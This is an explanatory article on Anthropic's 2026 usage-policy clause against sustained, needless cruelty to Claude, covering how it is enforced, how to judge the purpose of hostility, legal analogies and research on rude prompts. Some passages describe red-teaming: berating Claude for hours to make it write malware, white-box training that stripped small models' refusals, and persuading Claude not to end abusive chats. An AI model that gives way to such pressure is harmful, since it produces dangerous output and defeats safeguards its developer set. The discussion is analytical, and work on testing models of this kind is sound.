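# Judging the purpose of hostile behaviour towards AI models, and appealing against account bans

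## The rule against cruelty to Claude and how AI companies enforce their policies

Companies that offer AI models to the public publish rules on what users may do with them, called a usage policy or acceptable use policy. The policy typically forbids things like running scams or harassing people, and the company can restrict or close the account of a user who breaks it. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a revised usage policy with a new kind of rule about how users treat the models themselves. It forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This rule, referred to here as the cruelty clause, took effect on 12 November 2026.

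Anthropic wants the clause to cover only extreme cases, in which the cruelty has no discernible purpose. But people are hostile to chatbots for many reasons. A user may have lost an afternoon's work to bad code, be writing dialogue for a torturer, or want to find out how the model behaves under pressure. The purpose test is the question of whether hostile behaviour has such a purpose. A person or program has to answer it, often using only the text of the conversation. A wrong answer could lead to a user losing their account, and it then matters whether they learn why and can get the decision corrected.

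### The clause and the announcement

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists the rule against cruelty to Claude last of nine items under the heading "Do Not Engage in Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". The heading is part of the policy's universal standards, which apply to every user and every use. The other eight items protect people from conduct such as promoting suicide, encouraging eating disorders and spreading intimate images without consent, and one of them also covers the glorification of cruelty to animals. Only the ninth concerns how the model is treated. It fits a little awkwardly with the policy's stated aim of preventing "real-world harm", unless harm to a model can count as that.

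Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force from June 2024, had no clause against cruelty to Claude. The corresponding heading was "Do Not Create Psychologically or Emotionally Harmful Content". The change from restricting content to restricting conduct matters because a user can insult Claude for an hour without Claude producing anything harmful.

Anthropic explains the clause in a separate post, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which summarises the yearly revision. Most of the revision concerns other subjects, including influence operations, weapons, surveillance and machines that act without human approval. Rijo (2026) wrote *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* for the marketing trade on the day the policy took effect, and led with networks of fake websites.

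On cruelty, Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the company at most length. Anthropic intends the rule for "extreme cases" alone, those of users who "repeatedly act cruelly" towards its models and do so "with no discernible purpose". The same phrases appear, with small differences, in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Anthropic then exempts four kinds of behaviour:

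- common versions of user frustration, such as swearing at Claude after it has broken a program;
- pushback, which would include contradicting its answers or insisting on a correction;
- dark creative themes, for example a torture scene in a novel;
- model testing and research. This takes in red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking or provoking a model in order to find its faults.

The announcement and the clause only partly match. "Repeatedly" in the announcement corresponds to "sustained" in the clause, and the missing purpose corresponds to "needless". However, the clause is not limited to extreme cases, and the policy omits the four exemptions, although Anthropic writes exemptions into other parts of it. The section on computer systems permits authorised security research, and the rule on impersonation allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A novelist whom Anthropic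 suspected of cruelty to Claude would have to rely on the announcement, which is a company blog post. The post gives no threshold either, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not set out precisely when repeated behaviour becomes prohibited cruelty.

The exemptions apply only to this clause. Anthropic's policy also forbids users to glorify graphic violence or to bypass Claude's guardrails without prior authorisation, for instance by jailbreaking, which means manipulating a model into producing what its developer has trained it to refuse. Someone who torments Claude to test it may therefore be exempt from the cruelty clause but still break the rule on guardrails.

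### Banning a behaviour and banning a user

Anthropic says it enforces the clause primarily through Claude's ability to end a conversation. The company gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, and described it then as a last resort for use after refusals and attempts at redirection had failed. Ending a conversation closes the chat but does not affect the user's account.

The policy sets no specific penalty for cruelty. If Anthropic suspects a violation of any of its rules, it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Throttling an account means slowing it down or rationing its use, and users call suspension or termination a ban. Read literally, this wording allows Anthropic to ban somebody for cruelty to Claude, but the company has not announced that it will. On 9 October, Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed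 whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts.

Much of the coverage confused prohibiting cruelty to Claude with banning the users responsible. The news spread through a screenshot that Jane Manchun Wong posted on X with the comment that Anthropic "may start banning people for bullying Claude". Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that "Edwin from Claudedevs" replied to the post, pointing out that ending chats would remain the primary response. By then, headlines were already on the way. The confusion comes partly from the word "ban", which can apply to a behaviour or a person. CBS News applied it to the behaviour. The headline of Kimmins (2026), *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, applies it to people, which the policy does not support as a statement of fact.

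The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026), an automated audit of the coverage, compared 13 headlines with the policy's text and rated 5 as supported and 8 as stretched. These counts are a rough indication at best, because the judge was Claude Opus 5, a language model made by the company under discussion. Even so, the audit correctly concludes from the documents that it remains open whether a breach of this clause alone can lead to a suspended account.

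Claude can end conversations, the primary enforcement mechanism, only on Claude.ai, the chat service, and in Claude Code, the programming tool. The policy also binds many others, including businesses that build Claude into their own products and the customers who use those products. Where Claude cannot end the conversation, only the general sanctions remain, and they may well fall on the business that holds the account, even though its customer did the insulting.

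### From "learn" to "suspect"

The general sentence has also changed, which affects every rule in the policy. In 2024 it began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy", and it now begins "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy". Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, an older, undated text, used "If we discover". Anthropic can learn of or discover a violation only if it happened, but it can suspect one that didn't, and "may have" weakens the condition further.

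The wording most likely changed from "learn" to "suspect" in October 2026, in the same revision that added the cruelty clause. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the sanctions in the sentence at issue also changed that month, from "may throttle, suspend, or terminate" to the present, longer list. In March 2026 it recorded only the removal of a subtitle. ConductAtlas does not quote the sentence's opening words, though, so the switch could have come a year earlier, in the one full revision between the 2024 policy and the present one. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that revision, with effect from 15 September 2025.

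The rewriting also helped users by restoring warnings to the list of sanctions. The older *Acceptable Use Policy* included them, but the 2024 version did not. Anthropic can now act on weaker grounds than before, and termination requires no firmer suspicion than a warning does. The wording doesn't establish how much evidence Anthropic's enforcement staff demanded before the change, or demand now. The standard of evidence matters more for the cruelty clause than for most rules, because an observer has to infer that behaviour had no purpose, whereas a stolen credit card is a matter of record. Under the present wording, the company need only suspect that there was no purpose.

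### Reasons for the rule, and the objection to it

Anthropic's own reason is model welfare, meaning any morally significant interests an AI model may have. The company described conversation-ending in 2025 as part of its "exploratory work on potential model welfare", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) places the new clause in the same context. Anthropic does not assert that Claude is conscious. According to Goa, the researcher Kyle Fish put the probability at 15% in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned itself 15 to 20% in tests that Anthropic published with the model. The second figure is weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing will produce some answer to such a question whether or not it is conscious. The argument for the rule is precautionary, so it does not need a precise number, and forbidding cruelty that serves no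 purpose seems to harm nobody. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a reader's summary on the technology forum Slashdot, gives the company's position as being that there is no evidence that Claude can suffer, but that uncertainty warrants care.

A different argument concerns the user's own habits and requires no view about machine minds. Immanuel Kant held that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard in dealings with people as well. The same might be true of a person who practises cruelty on something that answers in fluent human language. This is an empirical question, and the opposite is also possible, since a user who rages at a machine may spare the people nearby. The exemptions fit this argument badly. The first behaviour Anthropic exempts is swearing at Claude out of plain frustration, but a user who does this every working day ought to worry the company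 a good deal if habits were its concern.

Another argument for the rule is its effect on other people. A user who has grown coarser may mistreat colleagues or family, and people who post their abuse of a chatbot online may make such treatment look normal. The rule would then serve the policy's aim of preventing real-world harm. But the same list already forbids users to shame, bully or harass individuals, so this rule could protect other people only indirectly. It also applies to cruelty that no third person sees. Of the three arguments, model welfare best explains why Anthropic wrote the rule about models.

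The main objection is that the rule treats software as a person. William Hughes makes it mockingly in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, where he reserves the right to curse at Claude as he would at a broken toaster. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reports that the clause set off a "huge debate" about anthropomorphising AI, or ascribing human traits to it. Some people deny that an AI could be conscious at all, and Goa names two who have done so publicly, Pope Leo XIV and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. If they are right, the welfare argument for the rule fails. A defender can reply that precaution requires only that nobody can rule out Claude being conscious, not that Claude is a person or even probably conscious. The strength of that reply depends on the sanction. When Claude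 closes a chat, a user who meant no harm has to open another, and a small chance of sparing a model some suffering may well be worth that. A mistaken ban is harder to justify, because it takes a tool away from someone who certainly has interests and may need it for work, in order to protect a model that may have none.

### The steps of enforcement

A company reaches a final decision about an account in several steps, starting with writing the rule, and a mistake at one step can pass through all the rest. Once the rule is written, the company has to detect violations. Large services rely on classifiers, which are automated systems, often language models, that label whether a message or conversation breaks a given rule. A false positive is permitted behaviour that a classifier flags or the company punishes. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged conversations that really break the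 rule, and it depends partly on the base rate, the share of all conversations that really break it. A person or a second system then reviews what was flagged and, under the cruelty clause, applies the purpose test. The company then chooses a sanction, anything from closing a chat to a ban, which here means suspending or terminating a user's or an organisation's account. It may also notify the user. A statement of reasons is a notice that tells the user what the company decided, on what facts, under which rule and how to contest it. Finally, the user can appeal, which means asking the company to review its decision. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the company reversing the ban.

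## What "needless" and "no discernible purpose" ask someone to decide

Anyone applying the purpose test has to decide how long the hostility must last, whether a user with a purpose can still go too far, which purposes count, and who must be able to see them. Anthropic doesn't define any of the terms in the cruelty clause, although it is more exact elsewhere in the same policy. For example, it defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of local law, and its requirements for high-risk advice include a list of areas and a list of exclusions. Anthropic says most of the 2026 revision clarifies existing rules, partly by adding examples, but the cruelty clause doesn't include any examples.

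### How much is "sustained"

The clause could measure duration in messages, conversations or weeks, and the choice affects who breaks it. A programmer might send Claude sixty insults in twenty minutes after a failed software release, while another user opens a new chat every night for a month to send one vicious message. The programmer is worse if we count messages, but only the other user's abuse is sustained if we count days. Claude's ability to end a chat suits the programmer's case better, because the nightly pattern is visible only in the account's history. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the target of that ability as "persistently harmful or abusive user interactions", which doesn't specify the unit either.

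A rule can work without setting a number of acts. New York's crime of stalking in the fourth degree requires a "course of conduct", a term the legislature never defined. New York Courts' *Stalking in the Fourth Degree*, a model jury instruction, cites a reading of the term as a series of acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose", and notes that one appeal court found no error in leaving it undefined. On that reading, sixty messages form one course of conduct because they share a single aim, so deciding whether abuse is "sustained" requires some view of its purpose.

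How long hostility lasts is also ambiguous evidence of its purpose. Frustration over a bug tends to pass, so that explanation becomes hard to believe by the third week of abuse. But three weeks would be normal for someone writing a novel, or for a tester who repeats one insult a thousand times with small variations.

### Needless cruelty and purposeless cruelty

Anthropic's announcement concerns cruelty with no discernible purpose, while the clause forbids needless cruelty. All purposeless cruelty is needless, but cruelty can have a purpose and still go beyond what that purpose requires. For example, a tester might want to know whether Claude writes worse code after a string of insults. Two hundred abusive prompts are enough to answer the question, but the tester sends another five thousand, each nastier than the last. Anybody could see the purpose from the prompts, so the announcement's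 wording would cover none of them, even though the last five thousand were needless.

The UK's law on cruelty to animals takes the wider reading. Section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, and sets out what a court should consider in deciding whether suffering was unnecessary:

- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it;
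- whether the conduct complied with any relevant law, licence or code of practice;
- whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting a person, property or another animal;
- whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose;
- whether the conduct was that of a reasonably competent and humane person in the circumstances.

The list of considerations in the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* is not exhaustive, and courts should weigh the relevant ones against each other, according to the government's explanatory notes. A court may well find a horse's suffering during riot control necessary because the police are protecting people or property. In a pest control case, the court considers whether the purpose was legitimate, whether the suffering was proportionate and how far the person could have reduced it.

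Proportionality is harder to judge in research, because researchers may be studying the excess itself. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes the AI Torture Chamber, a project that injected a signal associated with pain into freely downloadable models at rising doses. From twice the baseline dose, nearly everything the models produced read as suffering. Past roughly six to ten times the baseline, they stopped producing sentences and fell into loops. A critic might argue that the experiment should have stopped at twice the baseline, but nobody could have observed the loops at that dose. The project did not use Claude, so Anthropic's clause would not have covered it. A reviewer applying "needless" to similar work on Claude would have to judge which results were worth having.

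### "No legitimate purpose" in New York law

New York's stalking law has a phrase closer to the one in Anthropic's announcement. A person commits the offence by intentionally, "and for no legitimate purpose", engaging in a course of conduct directed at a specific person, when he knows or should know that it will have certain harmful effects. Paul Stuart challenged those words before the New York Court of Appeals in *People v. Stuart* (2003). On Valentine's Day 2000 he had given flowers to a 22-year-old student he did not know, and later that month he gave her chocolates and a portrait he had drawn of her. After she made it clear that she wanted no further contact, he followed her almost daily for five weeks, to her dormitory, her gym and local shops. She went to the police five times before they arrested him.

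Stuart argued that an ordinary person could not know what "no legitimate purpose" meant, so the law would be enforced arbitrarily. To survive such a challenge in American courts, a criminal law has to give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids and give officials clear standards for enforcing it. Judge Rosenblatt, writing for the court, held that the stalking law did both. He read "no legitimate purpose" to mean that nothing explains or justifies the contact except a wish to frighten, threaten or hound the other person.

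The court upheld the phrase largely because of the words around it. The offender must intend the conduct and direct it at one person. The victim's fear must be reasonable and the harm material, so an unusually sensitive complainant's reaction is not enough for a conviction. Where the charge is harm to mental or emotional health, someone must also have clearly told the offender to stop. The legislature chose to focus on what stalkers do and not to require proof that they meant to frighten anybody. Rosenblatt explained that many stalkers are disturbed, some believe they are winning the victim's love, and their motives may be impossible to establish.

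The cruelty clause has little of this support. "Abusive" and "cruel" are nearly as open to interpretation as "needless", and the clause requires neither proof of harm nor a warning, so the decision depends much more on the purpose test. Rosenblatt also relied on an older case about jostling, in which the court upheld a law against needlessly putting a hand close to a stranger's pocket or handbag, partly because the conduct was "easily avoided by the innocent-minded". But a novelist writing a torturer's lines cannot avoid cruel language without giving up the scene, and a tester has the same problem.

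*Stuart* is also a narrow ruling. The court found the law clear as applied to Stuart, who had pursued a stranger for nearly eight weeks, and concluded from this that the law could not be void in general. The Chief Judge wrote separately to object to that approach. The decision establishes that the phrase is clear enough to cover Stuart's conduct, but it establishes much less about doubtful cases. An intermediate court's earlier ruling in *People v. Stuart* cited comparable laws in Florida, Delaware and Michigan that had withstood vagueness challenges. The phrase was still in the statute in September 2025, according to WomensLaw's *Sec. 120.45. Stalking in the fourth degree*.

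New York's top court has rejected other loose wording. It struck down a loitering law that depended on whether a suspect gave a "satisfactory explanation", because the law left the decision entirely to the police. The court later held a provision on aggravated harassment vague and overbroad, and New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports that an appeal court then had to vacate a conviction under it.

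### Amusement and mixed motives

People seldom act for no reason at all. A user who makes Claude beg for its life because the begging is funny has a purpose. If every kind of amusement counted, the clause would exempt people who enjoy being cruel, the group it seems designed to cover. So "purpose" has to mean something like "legitimate purpose", which both the British and the New York laws require. On Rosenblatt's reading, wanting to frighten someone doesn't justify frightening them, and by the same logic, enjoying cruelty cannot justify it.

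This view still permits plenty of amusement. Friends trade insults for fun, and a user may want to do the same with Claude in a roast battle. A reviewer could ask whether the fun depends on the model appearing to suffer. A roast works just as well, and probably better, if Claude insults the user back, but someone who wants to watch it plead gets nothing from a cheerful reply. A comedy sketch about a pleading robot is harder to judge because the apparent suffering is part of the joke. Anthropic's exemption for dark creative themes probably covers it if the user is really writing a sketch.

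Motives can also be mixed or change. A user may start with a bug, lose patience, and carry on for another hour because it feels good. Under the New York definition, the prosecution has to show that the person had no purpose except to hound, frighten, intimidate or threaten, so one genuine reason defeats the charge. Anthropic's "no discernible purpose" reads the same way. Under the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, a genuine reason is only one factor to weigh. The New York approach fits better for a clause that Anthropic reserves for extreme cases, provided the reviewer remembers that a reason for the first hour of abuse may not explain the second. Otherwise, a user could excuse a month of abuse by pointing to the bug that started it.

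### What the user meant and what an observer can see

Anthropic does not specify who must be able to discern a purpose. In practice Claude judges first, because enforcement is mainly through Claude ending conversations. Claude can ask the user what the hostility is for, which a classifier labelling the text afterwards cannot do. A human reviewer who can see the account's other conversations might find a purpose there, for example that the user is writing a play.

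The observer could also be hypothetical, like the "reasonably competent and humane person" of the British Act. But a reasonable outsider may know little about how people test AI models, and may mistake what a specialist would recognise as a controlled experiment for senseless repetition. Knowledgeable observers can discern more purposes, so whether a user has broken the clause could depend on how much the observer knows.

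The difference matters most when an observer would misjudge the user's actual aim. Imagine a playwright who wants to find out how an AI responds to abuse. For three evenings she tells Claude that it is worthless and will soon be deleted, and orders it to beg. She never mentions the play, because she suspects that doing so would make the answers theatrical. Her actual aim is research for a piece of fiction, which Anthropic permits. An observer who saw only the chat would conclude that she had abused Claude with no discernible purpose.

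Suppose a man sends the same messages because he enjoys it, but falsely writes "this is for a play" at the top. He breaches the clause if "purpose" means his actual aim, but not if it means the aim an observer would infer.

The announcement's phrase "no discernible purpose" points to the purpose that someone can infer, while "needless" in the clause reads more naturally as a question about the person's actual purpose. Judging by inferred purpose penalises people who do not explain themselves and favours those who type a one-sentence explanation, which takes almost no effort. The company mostly lacks the knowledge it would need to judge actual purpose.

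Courts try to infer a person's actual purpose from outward signs. In a stalking appeal published by New York Courts (2009), the judges held that the "nature, content and volume" of the defendant's unwanted e-mails showed that they had no legitimate purpose. Judging a user's purpose from a chat log is similar. However, a person needs a good reason to keep writing to someone who wants no contact, but no reason to message Claude, because it is a service that exists to answer messages.

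### When the record is silent

Users have little reason to explain their hostility to a chatbot, so much depends on what an observer should conclude when they don't. Taken literally, the "no discernible purpose" test is met whenever an observer finds no purpose in the text, even if the user had one. By contrast, under the instruction from New York Courts, the prosecution must prove the absence of a legitimate purpose beyond a reasonable doubt as part of its case, and the jury must acquit if it fails to do so.

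A prosecutor can prove a negative like this by ruling out the explanations that are realistic on the facts. A defendant who offers no explanation makes this easier to do, and Rosenblatt remarked that Stuart had "offered no explanation" for his behaviour. Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which stays with the accuser, from the accused's practical need to answer strong evidence.

A similar arrangement could work for the cruelty clause. At first, silence would count in the user's favour. Claude could then ask about the purpose, or ask the user to change course, much as it already has to attempt redirection before ending a chat. The request would work like the warning in New York's law, and a user who responded with more of the same would have supplied some evidence. A refusal to explain should still not settle the matter, because some users, such as the playwright, could not defend their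 experiment without spoiling it. Treating refusal as decisive would also make the clause more like the loitering law, which required people to satisfy an official who had no stated standard.

Anthropic has not said who bears the burden of proof. Its policy now requires only suspicion, so a record that gives no indication of purpose could be enough for a sanction. Anthropic's enforcement figures page still has the older "learn" wording, under which such a record would not be enough, because nobody can learn from it alone that there was no purpose.

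### Where the legal comparison fails

Courts hear witnesses, let the accused answer and publish their reasons, so a vague phrase can become clearer from case to case. For example, the definition in *Stuart* went into New York's model jury instruction five months after the decision. When Claude closes a chat, it publishes no reasons, so the next user can't learn from the decision.

Both laws also protect beings known to suffer. A court can find that a student was terrified or that a horse was in pain, and then ask whether anything justified it. Nobody can yet establish that Claude suffers, so a reviewer has no definite harm to weigh against the purpose. Claude is also both complainant and judge when it ends a chat over cruelty to itself, which no court would allow.

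The comparison can also be too strict on Anthropic. The vagueness doctrine restrains governments, which can imprison people, and not private companies that close a chat. It is only a point of comparison for the cruelty clause.

### Rules, standards and published examples

Anthropic could have written a more precise clause, but that would have taken more work. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. They leave much of the content of a standard, such as a prohibition on dangerous driving, to whoever later judges what the driver did. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder to follow and apply, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict the judgement and every judge has to make it afresh. Kaplow concludes that rules suit conduct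 that occurs often and in similar forms, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

If the clause were written as a rule, it might forbid sending more than fifty abusive messages in a week. Users would know the limit, but they could also stay just under it. The programmer with the failed release would break the rule in twenty minutes, while the user who sends one vicious message a night never would. A more detailed rule could correct some of this. As Kaplow points out, how complex a law is and whether its content is set in advance are separate questions.

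There are good reasons to leave the clause open. Nobody knows what would hurt a model, if anything could, so a detailed list written in 2026 would be largely guesswork. New features may also allow abuse that nobody has thought of. If the threshold were published, a determined abuser could see how far they could go without crossing it. Anthropic wants the clause only for extreme cases, on which most people would probably agree. The usual consequence is a closed chat, so a user who misjudges the line loses little. If extreme cases are rare and differ from each other, they are the kind for which Kaplow prefers a standard.

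The last point is weaker than it looks, because enforcement requires many more decisions than there are violations. Each extreme case has to be separated from everyday swearing, which is presumably common. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all reasons together, far too many for people to deliberate at length over each one. At that scale a company has to rely heavily on automated systems, which need instructions or training examples. Those instructions or examples amount to a more precise version of the clause, so users are held to a rigid rule that they should be able to read but cannot. If human reviewers work from the bare wording instead, two of them may treat the same conversation differently.

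Published examples could help with this. Anthropic already uses them for high-risk advice, where explaining what a law says falls outside the requirements as long as the explanation stays general. For cruelty, its four exemptions describe only what it permits, and in broad terms. Suppose it added three cases:

- A user who makes Claude plead for its life night after night for laughs, and carries on after Claude has closed two chats, breaks the rule.
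- A user who wants a roast battle does not.
- A tester who continues for weeks after getting a result breaks the rule, unless the extra runs answer a further question.

Anthropic might decide any of these differently, but users would learn whether amusement and excess count, and roughly what "sustained" means. That would address most of the complaint about notice.

The examples would be less useful to the people and systems that enforce the clause, because each one gives the user's purpose as a fact, and in a real conversation the purpose is in doubt. Knowing that novelists may write torture scenes does not help a reviewer who cannot tell whether the user is a novelist. Examples for enforcement would have to start from what is visible, such as the user's messages, whether Claude asked for a reason and how the user replied. They would also have to show what to conclude when the user gives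 no reason. Such examples would be easier to exploit, because some abusers would learn to open with an acceptable reason. As long as the usual penalty is a closed chat, that risk seems tolerable in exchange for protecting honest users who never thought to explain themselves.

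## When hostile behaviour has a purpose, and what could show it

An insult reads much the same whether it comes from an angry programmer, a novelist or someone who enjoys being cruel. A reviewer usually learns more from its context, such as the task the user set beforehand and what the user did after Claude replied. These clues vary by purpose, and some purposes leave hardly any.

### Anger and distress

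Suppose a user asks Claude for a script to rename two hundred holiday photographs, and the script deletes them all. The user calls Claude a useless idiot. Claude apologises and suggests checking the backup folder. The user swears at it again, but checks the folder and reports that all but twelve of the photographs are back. Each insult follows a failure, and the user keeps giving Claude the information it needs to help, which someone who only wanted to be cruel would have little reason to do. The user's behaviour after that is stronger evidence, because most angry users stop once they have what they came for. If the abuse continues after the photographs are back, and shifts from the script to how Claude must feel about being so stupid, the lost photographs no longer explain it.

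The reviewer doesn't have to establish whose fault the failure was. People also get angry with software over their own mistakes, and the anger explains the insults either way.

Distress is harder to recognise. A man might write to Claude at three in the morning that it is worthless and that nobody would notice if it were gone. When Claude asks whether something has happened, he tells it to shut up, then writes that his wife moved out on Sunday, and then that he might as well be talking to a wall. He has set no task and Claude has made no mistake, so his first message looks just like cruelty. Without the remark about his wife, the record would contain only abuse. The remark suggests that he is distressed and may have been describing himself.

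Anthropic's exemption for common user frustration may not cover this man, since Claude did nothing to frustrate him. But the company has already made allowance for people in his position. SmarterArticles reports that when Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats in 2025, it ruled out using that ability where a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. A reviewer could apply the same caution to the purpose test and treat any sign of personal crisis as enough to explain the hostility.

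### Rudeness as a technique

Some users are hostile because they think it gets them better answers. An accountant might paste a tax calculation into the chat under the line "Get this wrong and I will have you deleted". After Claude does the calculation, the accountant pastes in the next one under the same line, without commenting on the first answer. The threat is always the same and always comes before a task, and the accountant ignores how Claude reacts to it, whereas an abuser would care more about Claude's reaction than about the tax.

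The accountant's belief has some published support. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in five tones, from very polite to very rude. Very rude questions began with lines such as "Hey gofer, figure this out". Over ten runs, the model's accuracy averaged 80.8% for very polite questions, 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones.

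On a test of 50 questions, though, four percentage points is two questions. The significance tests compared the ten runs with each other, so they show that the gap was stable on these questions but not that it would appear on others.

The gap all but vanished in a repeat. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, ran a 50-question test on GPT-4o again in February 2026 and got 82.2% for very polite questions and 82.6% for very rude ones, with neutral questions lowest at 80.4%. They also gave four models 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects. This time they added a threatening tone, with lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". Average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, was as follows:

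| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Compared with neutral wording, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by just over one. Dobariya and Kumar suspect that tone changes how much reasoning a model does on a question, but they call this speculative. In 2025 they had suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone. GPT-5-nano's results on the 50-question test seemed to support this, since it scored above 99% in every tone, but tone had a large effect on its scores on the harder questions.

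Other researchers have found little benefit from hostility. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on six subjects. Very rude prompts generally did worse than neutral or very polite ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in a few humanities tasks, mainly philosophy and professional law, and never for Gemini. The Wharton business school's 2025 *Prompting Science Report* on threats and tips found that neither had much effect on average.

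Chance variation in a model's accuracy could easily lead a user to believe that rudeness works. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of very polite questions varied from 87.7% to 89.8% over ten runs. Someone who tried an insult once and got a slightly better result might well credit the insult.

Hostile wording is at best an unreliable technique, and with some models threats make the answers much worse. But the purpose test concerns what the user is trying to do, so an accountant who honestly believes that threats improve Claude's arithmetic has a purpose, even if the belief is false. A threat that improves nothing could still count as "needless" under the cruelty clause. Anthropic would do better to excuse the mistake, since researchers still disagree about the effect of threats.

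But the belief explains only some hostile behaviour. Both *Mind Your Tone* papers tested hostility of only a line or two before a single question, and neither reports scores by tone for Claude. Nothing in this research suggests that an hour of abuse helps, and no theory of prompting explains insults after a correct answer when the user has nothing else to ask.

### Fiction and role-play

A user might ask Claude to play Ivo, an android in a prison cell, while the user writes the warder's lines. The warder tells Ivo that technicians will wipe its memory at dawn, and Claude, as Ivo, pleads for one more day. The user then leaves the scene to complain that Ivo begs too soon, and asks for a version in which Ivo keeps its dignity until the last line. That complaint is good evidence that the user is writing fiction, because it concerns the effect on a reader. A plot that moves forward and characters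 who stay consistent from one session to the next are also evidence.

The story can also shrink until only the threats are left. The user stops naming the warder and starts insisting that Claude drop the part and admit that it is the one who is afraid. By then the user seems to want Claude itself to suffer, and Ivo looks like a pretext. This isn't conclusive, since a writer might want exactly that confession for a scene, but it gives the reviewer reason to ask what the user's purpose is.

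Role-play leaves less evidence of its purpose than a novel does, because many people play out dark scenes for an evening's entertainment, with no draft to revise and no interest in pacing. The operator, a business that builds Claude into its own product, may be able to help by giving Claude standing instructions that apply before the user's first message. If those instructions set up a horror game for adults, the warder's threats are part of the game the user signed up for.

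### Testing and the rule on guardrails

A tester might ask Claude to sort the same list of addresses forty times, twenty politely and twenty after a paragraph of abuse. After one of the abusive requests, Claude sorts the list and adds that it would prefer a different tone. The tester sends the next request without replying to this. The polite requests are the best evidence that the abuse has a purpose, because they let the tester compare Claude's responses with and without it, which someone who only wanted to be abusive would have no reason to do.

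Research on model welfare can look hostile. A researcher may insult Claude, offer it a choice between continuing and changing the subject, and record which it picks. Someone who read the log without the rest of the experiment would see a person being unpleasant to Claude and then asking how it feels.

Red-teaming by hand is harder to tell from cruelty. A red-teamer looking for a weakness watches each reply closely and pushes harder wherever Claude seems to give way, as a skilled bully does. Unlike a bully, a red-teamer usually wants a specific failure, such as Claude writing malicious code it should refuse, and has no reason to continue after getting it except to repeat or vary the test.

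How distressing a model's output looks is weak evidence of what the tester intended. In *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, a researcher describes using white-box testing (testing with access to a model's internals) to train small models to stop refusing requests. A bug in the training code led the models to produce text that looked like screaming. The researcher had not wanted this and was troubled enough to write about it.

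Red-teamers also face a conflict between Anthropic's exemption for model testing and its ban on unauthorised jailbreaking. A tester might berate Claude for three hours to find out whether it will give in and write malware. If accused of cruelty, the tester can cite the malware requests to show that the hostility had a purpose, but the more clearly the requests show this, the more strongly they also support a charge of attempted jailbreaking.

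The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, and Anthropic has a good reason to treat them differently. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous no matter who extracts them or why, so a ban on jailbreaking can't depend much on motive. Insulting a model doesn't create that danger, so whether it is allowed can depend on motive. Even so, a user who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that Anthropic permits unauthorised red-teaming in general.

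The line between testing and interference is also unclear. The tester who sorts addresses doesn't bypass anything, but a welfare researcher who persuades Claude not to end an abusive chat, to see what it does next, may be breaking the guardrail rule, which also forbids interfering with the product's "capabilities". Authorisation would settle the matter, but the rule doesn't describe how to get it. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include one on a Model Safety Bug Bounty Program and another on exceptions to the usage policy. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting faults, so it suits someone looking for jailbreaks better than someone studying how Claude responds to cruelty.

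### Art, research and the AI Torture Chamber

In fiction a character is cruel, but an artist may be cruel herself as part of a work. Suppose an artist tells Claude every evening for a month that she will delete it at midnight, and asks for a farewell letter. Each time she replies "Not sad enough" to the first letter and keeps the second. She plans to hang the thirty letters in a gallery. An abuser might also write "Not sad enough". The fixed format and the single letter kept each night suggest a series, but the best evidence of her purpose is the exhibition, which is outside the chat.

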